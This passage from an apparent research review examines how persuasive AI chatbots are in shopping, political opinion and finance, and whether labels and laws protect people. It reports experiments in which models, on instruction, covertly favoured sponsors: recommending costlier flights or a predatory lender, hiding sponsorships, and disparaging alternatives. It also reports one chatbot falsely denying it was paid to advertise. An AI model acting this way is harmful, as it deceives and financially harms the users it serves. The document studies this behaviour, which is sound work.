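The persuasive chatbots presented sponsored books more favorably than the others. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They were also 65 percentage points more likely to say that the sponsored book suited the reader's stated tastes, although the software had chosen it at random from the search results. They were 55 points more likely to add warnings or reservations to an unsponsored book. Outright false praise was rare and was 3 points more common for sponsored books, but the chatbots often made claims about a book's reputation that nobody could verify from the catalogue.

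Disparaging the alternatives seemed to work better than praising the sponsored book. Chatbots that expressed reservations only about the unsponsored books succeeded about 21 percentage points more often than chatbots that treated all the books alike, after adjusting for other tactics. Describing the alternatives in a flat, perfunctory way was associated with an increase of about 19 points, and linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes with about 12. These figures are correlations, because each chatbot chose its tactics during the conversation and may have used different ones with readers who were easier to persuade.

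A bookshop salesman or a dishonest catalogue could do the same things. The experiment had no group that read equally slanted descriptions on an ordinary web page, so it cannot separate the effect of conversation from that of biased text. A web page could have carried the flat descriptions of the other books, but tailoring to each reader needed a conversation or something like it.

The effect looks much larger than that of television, where doubling the advertising for a typical established brand raises its sales by about 1 per cent. But the chatbot supplied nearly all the information people had about the books, whereas shoppers who see a television commercial also draw on what they already know, and the commercial cannot change how every rival product is described.

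### Whether people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Only 22.3 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive, unlabelled chatbot reported bias, but about 80 per cent of the products they named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6 per cent reported bias, and 68 per cent of the products they named were sponsored.

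Most people never became suspicious, but those who did usually knew what to suspect. Some suspicion was groundless. The search group's scores imply that about 12 per cent of its members also reported bias, and their guesses about which books the search favoured were little better than chance.

Concealment made the chatbot's influence weaker as well as harder to notice. The secretive chatbots gave less personal praise and described the other books more fairly, which lowered their success rate by about 20 percentage points, to 40.7 per cent. That is still well above the rate for placement, but a seller who wants to avoid notice may have to accept less influence.

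The low score in the labelled group is harder to interpret. The question was about bias, and someone who saw a clear label might not have considered the chatbot biased, so the score does not mean that two-thirds of the group overlooked the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not apply them to the chatbot's advice.

People shown both the labels and the warning chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Labels may help a little, but more than half of the people who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them.

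This result is hard to reconcile with Mercier's view that people discount advice from speakers with something to sell. His best defence is that the participants had little reason to be vigilant. The book was free, and they had told the chatbot what they liked to read, so a sponsored suggestion could still be a good one.

### What the one-dollar test shows

To test whether people had really come to want the books, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a choice between keeping the book and taking a $1 bonus. If the chatbot had merely pressured people into a choice, those people should have been more likely than the others to take the money. But about 38 per cent of people in the persuasion groups kept their book, compared with 33 per cent in the search group and 30 per cent with the neutral chatbot, and all of these differences could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that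 the chatbots produced genuine conviction.

Another possible explanation is that few people cared much about the books. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet in every group more than 60 per cent of people preferred a dollar to a book. In a pilot study with a $2 bonus, nearly everyone took the money. Choices between books that people value at less than a dollar are much easier to steer than, for example, choices between mortgages.

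The test also can't measure how much people wanted the books beyond that one threshold. Someone who would have given up her first choice only for $5 might give up the sponsored book for $2, but the test would count her as equally satisfied with both. It can't distinguish a new taste from a mistaken belief either. A reader may keep a thriller because the chatbot led her to think critics loved it, and she can't find out whether she likes it until she has read it.

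Participants then learned the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and could change their minds. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. In the group with the openly persuasive, unlabelled chatbot, about one in seven of those who had initially kept their book gave it up. If everyone who gave up a book had chosen a sponsored one, and people were initially equally likely to keep sponsored and unsponsored books, then more than one in five of those who had initially kept a sponsored book gave it up.

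The drop was just as large in the labelled group, although the labels had disclosed the sponsorship from the start. Perhaps people had not taken in the labels until then. Or perhaps they gave up their books because they disliked learning that they had been in a study of manipulation, which would have little to do with the books.

Other answers also suggest that the chatbots changed what people chose more than what they wanted. People who used a chatbot enjoyed shopping more than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. The researchers did not follow readers over the next few months, so they could not check whether preferences shifted.

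### When the sponsored product costs more

The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, so people who followed the chatbot's advice lost little or nothing. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where the sponsor gains at the customer's expense. They tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with no human customers. They instructed each model to favour certain airlines but left the decision to the model. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an otherwise similar one at little more than half the price.

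Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the leading models of late 2025, the rates ranged from 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, with GPT-5.1 at 50 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro at 37 per cent. On average, models recommended the expensive flight 64 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to customers who seemed poor.

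To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers stated each customer's wealth and the airline's commission, and described the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

where c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the cheaper one, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model's general leaning towards sponsors is α, while β is how much it cares about the customer's extra cost and γ how much it cares about the company's commission. An extra $300, for example, is 30 per cent of the wealth of someone with $1,000 but only 0.15 per cent for someone with $200,000.

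Most models strongly favoured the sponsor, but became less likely to recommend its flight as the cost to the customer grew. They responded less consistently to the commission, which suggests they were mostly following a general request to favour the sponsor rather than working out how much the company would make. Even when a customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the expensive one 21 per cent of the time on average.

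In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with a non-sponsoring airline. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the best at protecting customers' money in the first test, almost never disclosed it. A company can't assume that a model that does well on one kind of conflict will do well on another.

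The researchers also tested models with sponsors whose services could hurt the customer, such as a predatory lender. GPT-5.1 recommended the lender 71 per cent of the time.

Stricter instructions changed the behaviour of most models, but not always in the intended direction. When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the expensive flight more than 90 per cent of the time. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight less often even when told to act only for the company. In the bookshop, the same Claude model promoted sponsored books about as well as rival models did. It may have done so because the books did readers no obvious harm.

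In a 2025 experiment, Sahand Sabour and colleagues tested whether 233 people would accept bad advice from a chatbot. Participants rated their options in invented scenarios before and after discussing them with a chatbot. Some scenarios were financial, such as choosing a purchase, and others were emotional, such as handling a conflict. One chatbot was meant to help, while two others had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option.

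In the financial scenarios, about 60 per cent of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot moved towards harmful options, compared with 36 per cent of those who talked to the helpful one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42 and 13 per cent. Giving one of the manipulative chatbots a list of psychological tactics made no clear difference. People's ratings evidently move a good deal in any such conversation, and people may be less careful in a hypothetical scenario than with their own savings. Still, the result weakens the argument that chatbots can steer people only between equally good options.

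### From the experiments to real shopping

Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, but a real customer about to spend £800 on a mattress can read reviews, ask a friend or ask another company's chatbot. If the second chatbot recommends something else, she has a reason to doubt the first. The protection this gives depends on how often people check. They are least likely to check small purchases, for which the bookshop experiment is the best guide.

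The experiment also took place in one session, with a median length of about 11 minutes. Over months, people could come to trust a chatbot and follow its recommendations more often, or they could learn to ignore them after a few disappointing purchases. A real advertiser's chatbot might do better than the one in the experiment, because the advertiser would aim its product at people likely to want it, whereas the researchers chose the sponsored books at random.

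Competition between sponsors would weaken the effect of sponsorship. In the experiment, only one book in each set of five was sponsored. If all five publishers paid, the chatbot could favour only some of them, and part of their spending would cancel out, as Hayek would have expected. Every participant chose exactly one book, so the results do not show that chatbots make people buy more in total. The closest evidence is the one-dollar test, in which persuasion had no clear effect on how many people kept a book.

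OpenAI's current advertisements are closer to the experiment's neutral placement than to its persuasion, provided they really have no effect on the answers. Sponsored Agents most resemble the labelled persuasion, but each represents a single business, and people reach it by clicking on that business's advertisement. The agent does not choose which rival products they see, nor does it write all the descriptions, so it may have fewer chances to cast doubt on the alternatives, the tactic most closely linked to success in the bookshop. An assistant like a dot, which narrows down the products before its user sees any, would have many more chances to do so if OpenAI ever allowed sponsors to influence it.

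Outsiders can't fully verify OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising, because they can't see its instructions or training data. They could partly test the claim by asking the same shopping questions from free accounts, which carry advertisements, and paid accounts, which do not. If free accounts recommended advertisers' products more often, after allowing for differences between the models each plan uses, that would be evidence of influence. Finding no difference would be less informative, because OpenAI could favour advertisers in everyone's answers.

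## How far can a chatbot change beliefs and actions beyond shopping?

Readers in the bookshop experiment had little at stake, since most would rather have had a dollar than the book they chose. People usually care more about immigration or their savings, and many have already made up their minds, so these subjects are a harder test for a chatbot. Even so, chatbots in large experiments have moved political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and they did better than skilled human persuaders in written conversations. But most of the effect faded within months, and the researchers paid people to take part.

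### Conversations on 707 political issues

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study found little benefit from personalisation, but it was mainly about what else makes a chatbot persuasive. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. There were 42,357 participants, according to Fabio Giglietto's summary of the paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

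The average conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first. A chat with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5, a chat was 52 per cent more persuasive than a message.

The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive by using Chai's method of choosing among several possible replies, but with a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The study's headline figure for such training is a gain of up to 51 per cent, but the leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

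The instructions given to the models also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some subtler techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different further training. A developer can therefore make a chatbot considerably more persuasive without making it larger, and perhaps without intending to.

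The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. An automatic fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts and 78 per cent when it had other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. Models in those conditions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate.

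The false claims do not seem to be why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce a lot of evidence quickly may run out of good evidence.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

People usually take choosing a president more seriously than shopping, and Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could influence that choice. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris model had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Reports differ on how far the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters. 404 Media's *Scientists Are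 Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51 points, while Polskie Radio attributes 2.3 to Czarnek, one of the researchers.

The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect that earlier experiments found for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". The figure measures movement along the scale, not the percentage of Trump's supporters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers Trump.

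The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such conversations can change attitudes and voting intentions in all three countries. Facts about policy persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities, and in each country models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia.

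Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Mercier would expect this to put them on their guard, yet their views still shifted. The result does not refute his view, because they might have shifted further if participants had thought the chatbot impartial. It also partly supports him, because he expects people to respond to reasons, and the chatbots relied mainly on reasons. But if people accept false reasons as readily as true ones, that is harder for his view to explain.

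### Manipulative tactics in policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it uses tactics that weaken people's reasoning. Their 10,101 participants came from Britain, the United States and India. Some considered a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and some compared two invented food supplements. Two-thirds discussed their topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to steer them towards one option. For half of these people, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining third read cards slanted towards one option.

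Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the chatbot was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when the chatbot was given only a goal. These figures are approximate because the model correctly classified 95 per cent of clear examples, but its classifications matched those of human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

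The table gives odds ratios for each outcome, relative to reading the cards. The first figure in each pair is for the chatbot told to manipulate, and the second is for the chatbot given only a goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their original view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched to the other side | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
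| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked some of their own bonus | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The chatbot had the largest effect in finance. Of the people who initially favoured the other fund, 62 per cent switched after talking to the chatbot given only a goal, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the cards. The effect on what people did with real money was smaller. About 60 per cent risked some of their bonus on their chosen investments after talking to that chatbot, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards.

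In health, 50 per cent of people who talked to the chatbot given only a goal strengthened their original view, compared with 58 per cent of people who read the cards. This is probably partly because the health cards looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and were much more persuasive than the finance cards, which strengthened only 17 per cent of people's views. The chatbot's measured effect therefore differs between topics partly because the cards it was compared with differed. People also found the chatbot repetitive and poorly informed about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

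Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more successful. On public policy, the chatbot told to manipulate used these tactics more than three times as often but had no significantly greater effect on any outcome. It was better at strengthening people's views in finance and at getting people to switch supplements. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely than others to change someone's mind, while those that maligned a group of people were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have used fear or guilt with people who were already resisting. Still, counting manipulative tactics measures process harm but is a poor way to predict outcome harm.

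### Chatbots against human persuaders

Studies that compare language models directly with people seem to contradict each other. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average standardised difference of only 0.02 in the models' favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments on many kinds of AI communicator, including newsreaders. That analysis also found no difference between AI and people in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing people's intentions.

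Yet one of the seven studies, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at talking people into particular quiz answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with people who had far more skill and stronger incentives, using thousands of live written conversations about British policies. These people included members of the public selected through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people, debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers who worked for a fundraising firm.

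| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

People lost to the AI despite strong incentives to win. All the debaters earned more for each conversation in which they did well against the AI, and the best won prizes of up to £1,000. They had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the contests with the public and the debaters was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

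Speed and length explain much more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to about 12.

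This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues analysed involved a single written message. A person can take as long as they need to write one, and readers see texts of similar length, so a model's speed gives it no advantage. The meta-analysis also covered studies only up to May 2025 and included models as old as GPT-3. After adjusting for the topic and the model, Hölbling and colleagues found that AI did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, but 12 results are too few to establish this firmly.

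On this evidence, an AI's arguments may be no better than a good debater's, but it can make many more of them in the same time. This advantage may be smaller in spoken conversation, where people can't easily take in 300 words at once. It could also matter less when the human persuader is an experienced salesperson or a friend, since the researchers tested neither.

Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. These results are the strongest evidence here against Mercier's account of vigilance, although few people could check dozens of claims during a 14-minute chat.

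### Signing petitions and giving money

People may change the opinions they report on a survey without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation of about seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The chatbots had instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade, which counts as attempted manipulation under the hidden-influence account.

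Across the versions tested, a chatbot's effect on opinions had almost no correlation with its effect on signatures (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot free to combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when they would act or asking them for small commitments first, increased it by 23.7 points.

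The likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. The chatbot therefore got many signers to act on a preference they already held, much as a reminder email gets a regular customer to buy coffee. Reminders can still matter a great deal in elections, where parties put much of their effort into getting their own supporters to vote.

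In the contest with human persuaders, the researchers also tested charitable giving. People talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. These are small sums, and signing a petition is easy, so neither study shows that a chatbot could persuade people to make a high-stakes decision, such as changing jobs or refusing a vaccine.

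### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to Fabio Giglietto's site. Effects that last this long are unlikely to come only from people trying to please the researchers. The commercials for Rick Perry, by comparison, lost most of their effect within a week.

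The contest with human persuaders had a much longer follow-up, between five and ten months after the conversations. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could have been chance. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect when people got another chance to donate about four and a half months later. A single conversation can thus still have a small effect months later, but a campaign that wanted the full effect on election day would have to hold its conversations shortly beforehand.

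### Attention and opposition outside the laboratory

The people in the experiments had already agreed to take part in a paid study. A campaign has to persuade busy people to start a conversation and keep reading, which may be harder than changing their minds once they do. If a campaign contacts a million voters and 2 per cent of them have a conversation that moves them 3.9 points, the average across all the voters moves by less than 0.1 points. A video a quarter as persuasive would move the average by about 0.5 points if half the voters watched it.

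People may also resent being approached in this way. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines the penalties that campaigns face for trying to persuade and for using AI. It asked people in Britain and the United States to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about a political issue.

Lack of attention is a much weaker limit on chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted to influence them would not need to recruit an audience. It could also repeat its arguments before their effect faded. The experiments tested only one or a few conversations, so they don't show whether the effects of hundreds would add up or whether people would come to distrust a chatbot that kept returning to the same point.

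People in these experiments also heard from only one persuader, whereas voters in a general election hear from both sides. This may be one reason Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact had no average effect. If rival parties used equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence should cancel out. Parties could also attack each other's chatbots as biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

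Competition offers less protection if both sides depend on the same few developers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

A man who wants shorter hospital waiting times may come to support a new tax because a chatbot tells him it would pay for 5,000 more nurses. His opinion of the tax has changed, but his goal is still shorter waiting times.

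Most of the persuasion in these experiments probably worked this way. Models that made more factual claims changed opinions more, and in the petition study, the chatbots that people said taught them the most also changed their opinions the most. The finance task also measured beliefs, since it asked people which investments would make the most money.

Some answers could reflect a change in preferences. One of the invented sleeping tablets worked within 20 minutes but often left people groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. Someone who switched to the faster one may have come to think grogginess was less likely, or to mind it less. Similarly, a person who learns how farmers keep pigs may come to care more about animals in general.

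The 1.9 points that remained after several months could come from either kind of change. To separate them, researchers would have to correct any false claims and then ask directly about trade-offs, such as how much extra tax people would pay for a shorter wait.

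## Do labels, warnings and laws protect people?

The three views of advertising lead to different remedies. People who think, like Galbraith, that advertising creates wants tend to favour restricting it, at least where children will see it. Those who think it mainly informs would make sellers disclose who paid for an ad, then leave the decision to the buyer. Those who worry about learning systems would change what the systems maximise. Researchers have tested labels far more thoroughly than the other remedies, and the results have been mostly disappointing.

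### Labels that readers miss

Many news sites sell *native advertising*, paid articles that look like the site's own stories. Often only a label distinguishes the two. In *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) tested how well these labels work by asking 800 American adults to read an article about mobile banking. More than 90 per cent saw a version labelled as paid content.

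Only 9 per cent of those people recognised the article as advertising. The figure was 3.4 per cent when the label read "partner content", 9.8 per cent for wording such as "sponsored content", and 12 per cent for the clearest label, which called the article a paid advertisement and named the bank. Large type on a red background raised recognition from 5.5 to 11 per cent. These figures may understate recognition, because the researchers first asked whether there had been any advertising on the page, and some readers may have thought they meant banners.

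A label's position also affects whether readers see it. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes an eye-tracking study in which 40 per cent of readers looked at a label at the top of the page and 90 per cent at one in the middle. Regulators could require better labels, but publishers have a reason to resist them. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 among those who did not.

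### Advertisements inside a chatbot's replies

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. They had 179 people use it for everyday tasks, such as planning a weekend away, without telling them that the study was about advertising. One group got no advertisements, one got hidden advertisements, and one got advertisements with a "sponsored" label that they could click for an explanation. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

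In the experiment in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), about half of the people who got a label did not notice it, and no more than four clicked on it. People who used GPT-4o with hidden advertisements rated it as more helpful and credible than people who used it without them, but these differences are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. Some participants mistook sponsors' links for references. Tang and Shin write that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products, but this rests on what participants said about themselves, because the experiment did not record purchases.

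Far more people asked the chatbot about the advertising than clicked on the label. One participant reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no. A false denial like this is worse than a missing label, because it misleads people who check in the most natural way, by asking. *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation by Tang, Sun and colleagues, recommends letting people control advertising from within the conversation and restricting it on subjects such as health.

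### Why people follow advice they know is paid for

A label can inform people without changing their choices. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. Labels had a correlation of 0.26 with recognising the content as advertising. If half of all readers recognised it, that would mean about 63 per cent of those given a label and 37 per cent of those not given one. But the correlation with intentions, such as the intention to buy, was −0.02, which could have been due to chance.

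Eisend and colleagues distinguish between recognising an advertisement and understanding that it is meant to persuade. Recognition alone made people remember the brand better without making them like it less. Understanding the intent did lower their opinion of the brand. This fits Friestad and Wright's idea that people have to apply what they know about selling, but it also means that a badly designed label may help the advertiser by making the brand more memorable. Labels improved recognition less among children and teenagers than among adults.

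Some buyers treat a label as a recommendation. Nair and Sahni (2016) ran an experiment with 265,975 users of the restaurant-search service Zomato. Some users saw a label on restaurants' paid listings, and others saw the same listings without one. The label increased calls to the restaurants by 77 per cent. The researchers think people took the spending as a sign of quality, as Nelson had argued, and found that better-rated restaurants were more likely to advertise. The same inference would have misled readers in the bookshop experiment, whose researchers chose the sponsored books at random.

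A label on a chatbot's sponsored product does not show whether sponsorship also affected how the chatbot described the other products. Suppose a woman asks for a good coffee, and the chatbot labels a dark roast "sponsored". She may discount its praise for the dark roast, but she has no reason to discount its lukewarm comments about four unsponsored coffees. This may be one reason the warning and labels in the bookshop had so little effect.

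*Position* (2026) proposes labelling the whole answer when a commercial connection affects its framing or the evidence it cites. That would be more informative, but the paper warns that if nearly every answer draws on some page that earns a commission, people could learn to ignore the labels or start to distrust sound advice. The paper therefore recommends testing different labels in controlled experiments before adopting them.

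### Rules against subliminal advertising

A regulator that bans a technique outright does not have to prove that a message changed anyone's choice. In January 1974 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, announced that subliminal messages, whether or not they worked, were against the public interest because they were intended to deceive. A few weeks earlier, a television commercial for a children's game had flashed the words "Get it". According to FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*, federal regulations still referred to the 1974 notice in 2025. Time reported that the FCC once made an emergency exception, letting a station, apparently KAKE in Wichita, use the technique when police wanted a serial killer to contact them, but he did not do so.

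Britain's *Communications Act 2003* requires the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, to prevent techniques that influence people "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". This is close to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, and "fully aware" could cover far more than flashed messages. But the requirement applies only to television and radio. The advertising regulator, the ASA, publishes a code for other advertising that forbids conveying a message "subliminally or surreptitiously", a rule that might cover a chatbot that conceals its sponsor.

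These bans place almost no burden on honest advertisers. The main objection is that they targeted a technique that probably has little effect and left much more persuasive ones legal.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of technology than the broadcasting rules, but it requires much more proof. Article 5, which took effect in February 2025, bans AI systems that meet three conditions. First, the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Second, the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Third, the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

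Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which of five loans to take out to repair her car. One lender has paid the chatbot's owner, who has instructed the chatbot to promote that lender's loan and hide the arrangement. The chatbot tells her this loan suits her circumstances and raises doubts about the other four, although one of them would cost her £1,500 less.

**Technique.** This part of the case would probably succeed, because the chatbot conceals its purpose and misleads her about the alternatives. It would probably fail if the chatbot had labelled the loan clearly and described all five accurately. The Act's preamble states that ordinary advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative. The case would be harder if the chatbot had learned from sales data to slant its advice, without being instructed to. The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have intended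 the manipulation, but under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a system can qualify even if nobody did.

**Distortion of behaviour** may be hard to prove, because the customer might have chosen the same loan anyway. In the bookshop experiment, assuming persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, it caused about 56 per cent of sponsored choices with the openly persuasive chatbot, but only about a third with the chatbot told to hide its intent. The more deceptive chatbot would therefore make it harder to prove that any particular customer had been swayed. A regulator could instead compare large groups of customers, or use the hidden instruction as evidence of the company's aim.

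**Significant harm.** An extra £1,500 is probably significant for someone who has to borrow to repair a car. If the chatbot had been promoting a £7 book or a bag of coffee, the case would almost certainly fail. The outcome is less clear if a million customers each overpaid by £2, because the Act mentions harm to groups but does not explain how to add up small losses.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban does not require a deceptive technique, so it might apply if the company promoted an expensive lender mainly to people in debt.

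Ordinary consumer law has a lower threshold than Article 5. Orhun (2016) explains that under American law, a misleading practice is deceptive if it is likely to affect a reasonable consumer's decision, and the law then presumes that the consumer was injured. EU law on unfair commercial practices is much the same. Secretly promoting a bag of coffee could therefore be illegal even though Article 5 did not apply. The best defence of Article 5's high threshold is that a lower one might expose a great deal of normal advertising to enormous fines. But all these laws deal with decisions, so none of them would easily apply to a system that slowly changed someone's tastes without leading her to any one bad purchase.

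### Feeds, children and addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. It bans them from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, and from using any profile to target advertisements at users they are reasonably certain are minors. Advertisers can still reach children without profiles, for example by placing a cereal commercial beside a cartoon. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. This may help people who want one, but most users keep the default, and people who switched off the algorithm in the experiments on X and Facebook did not detectably change their political attitudes.

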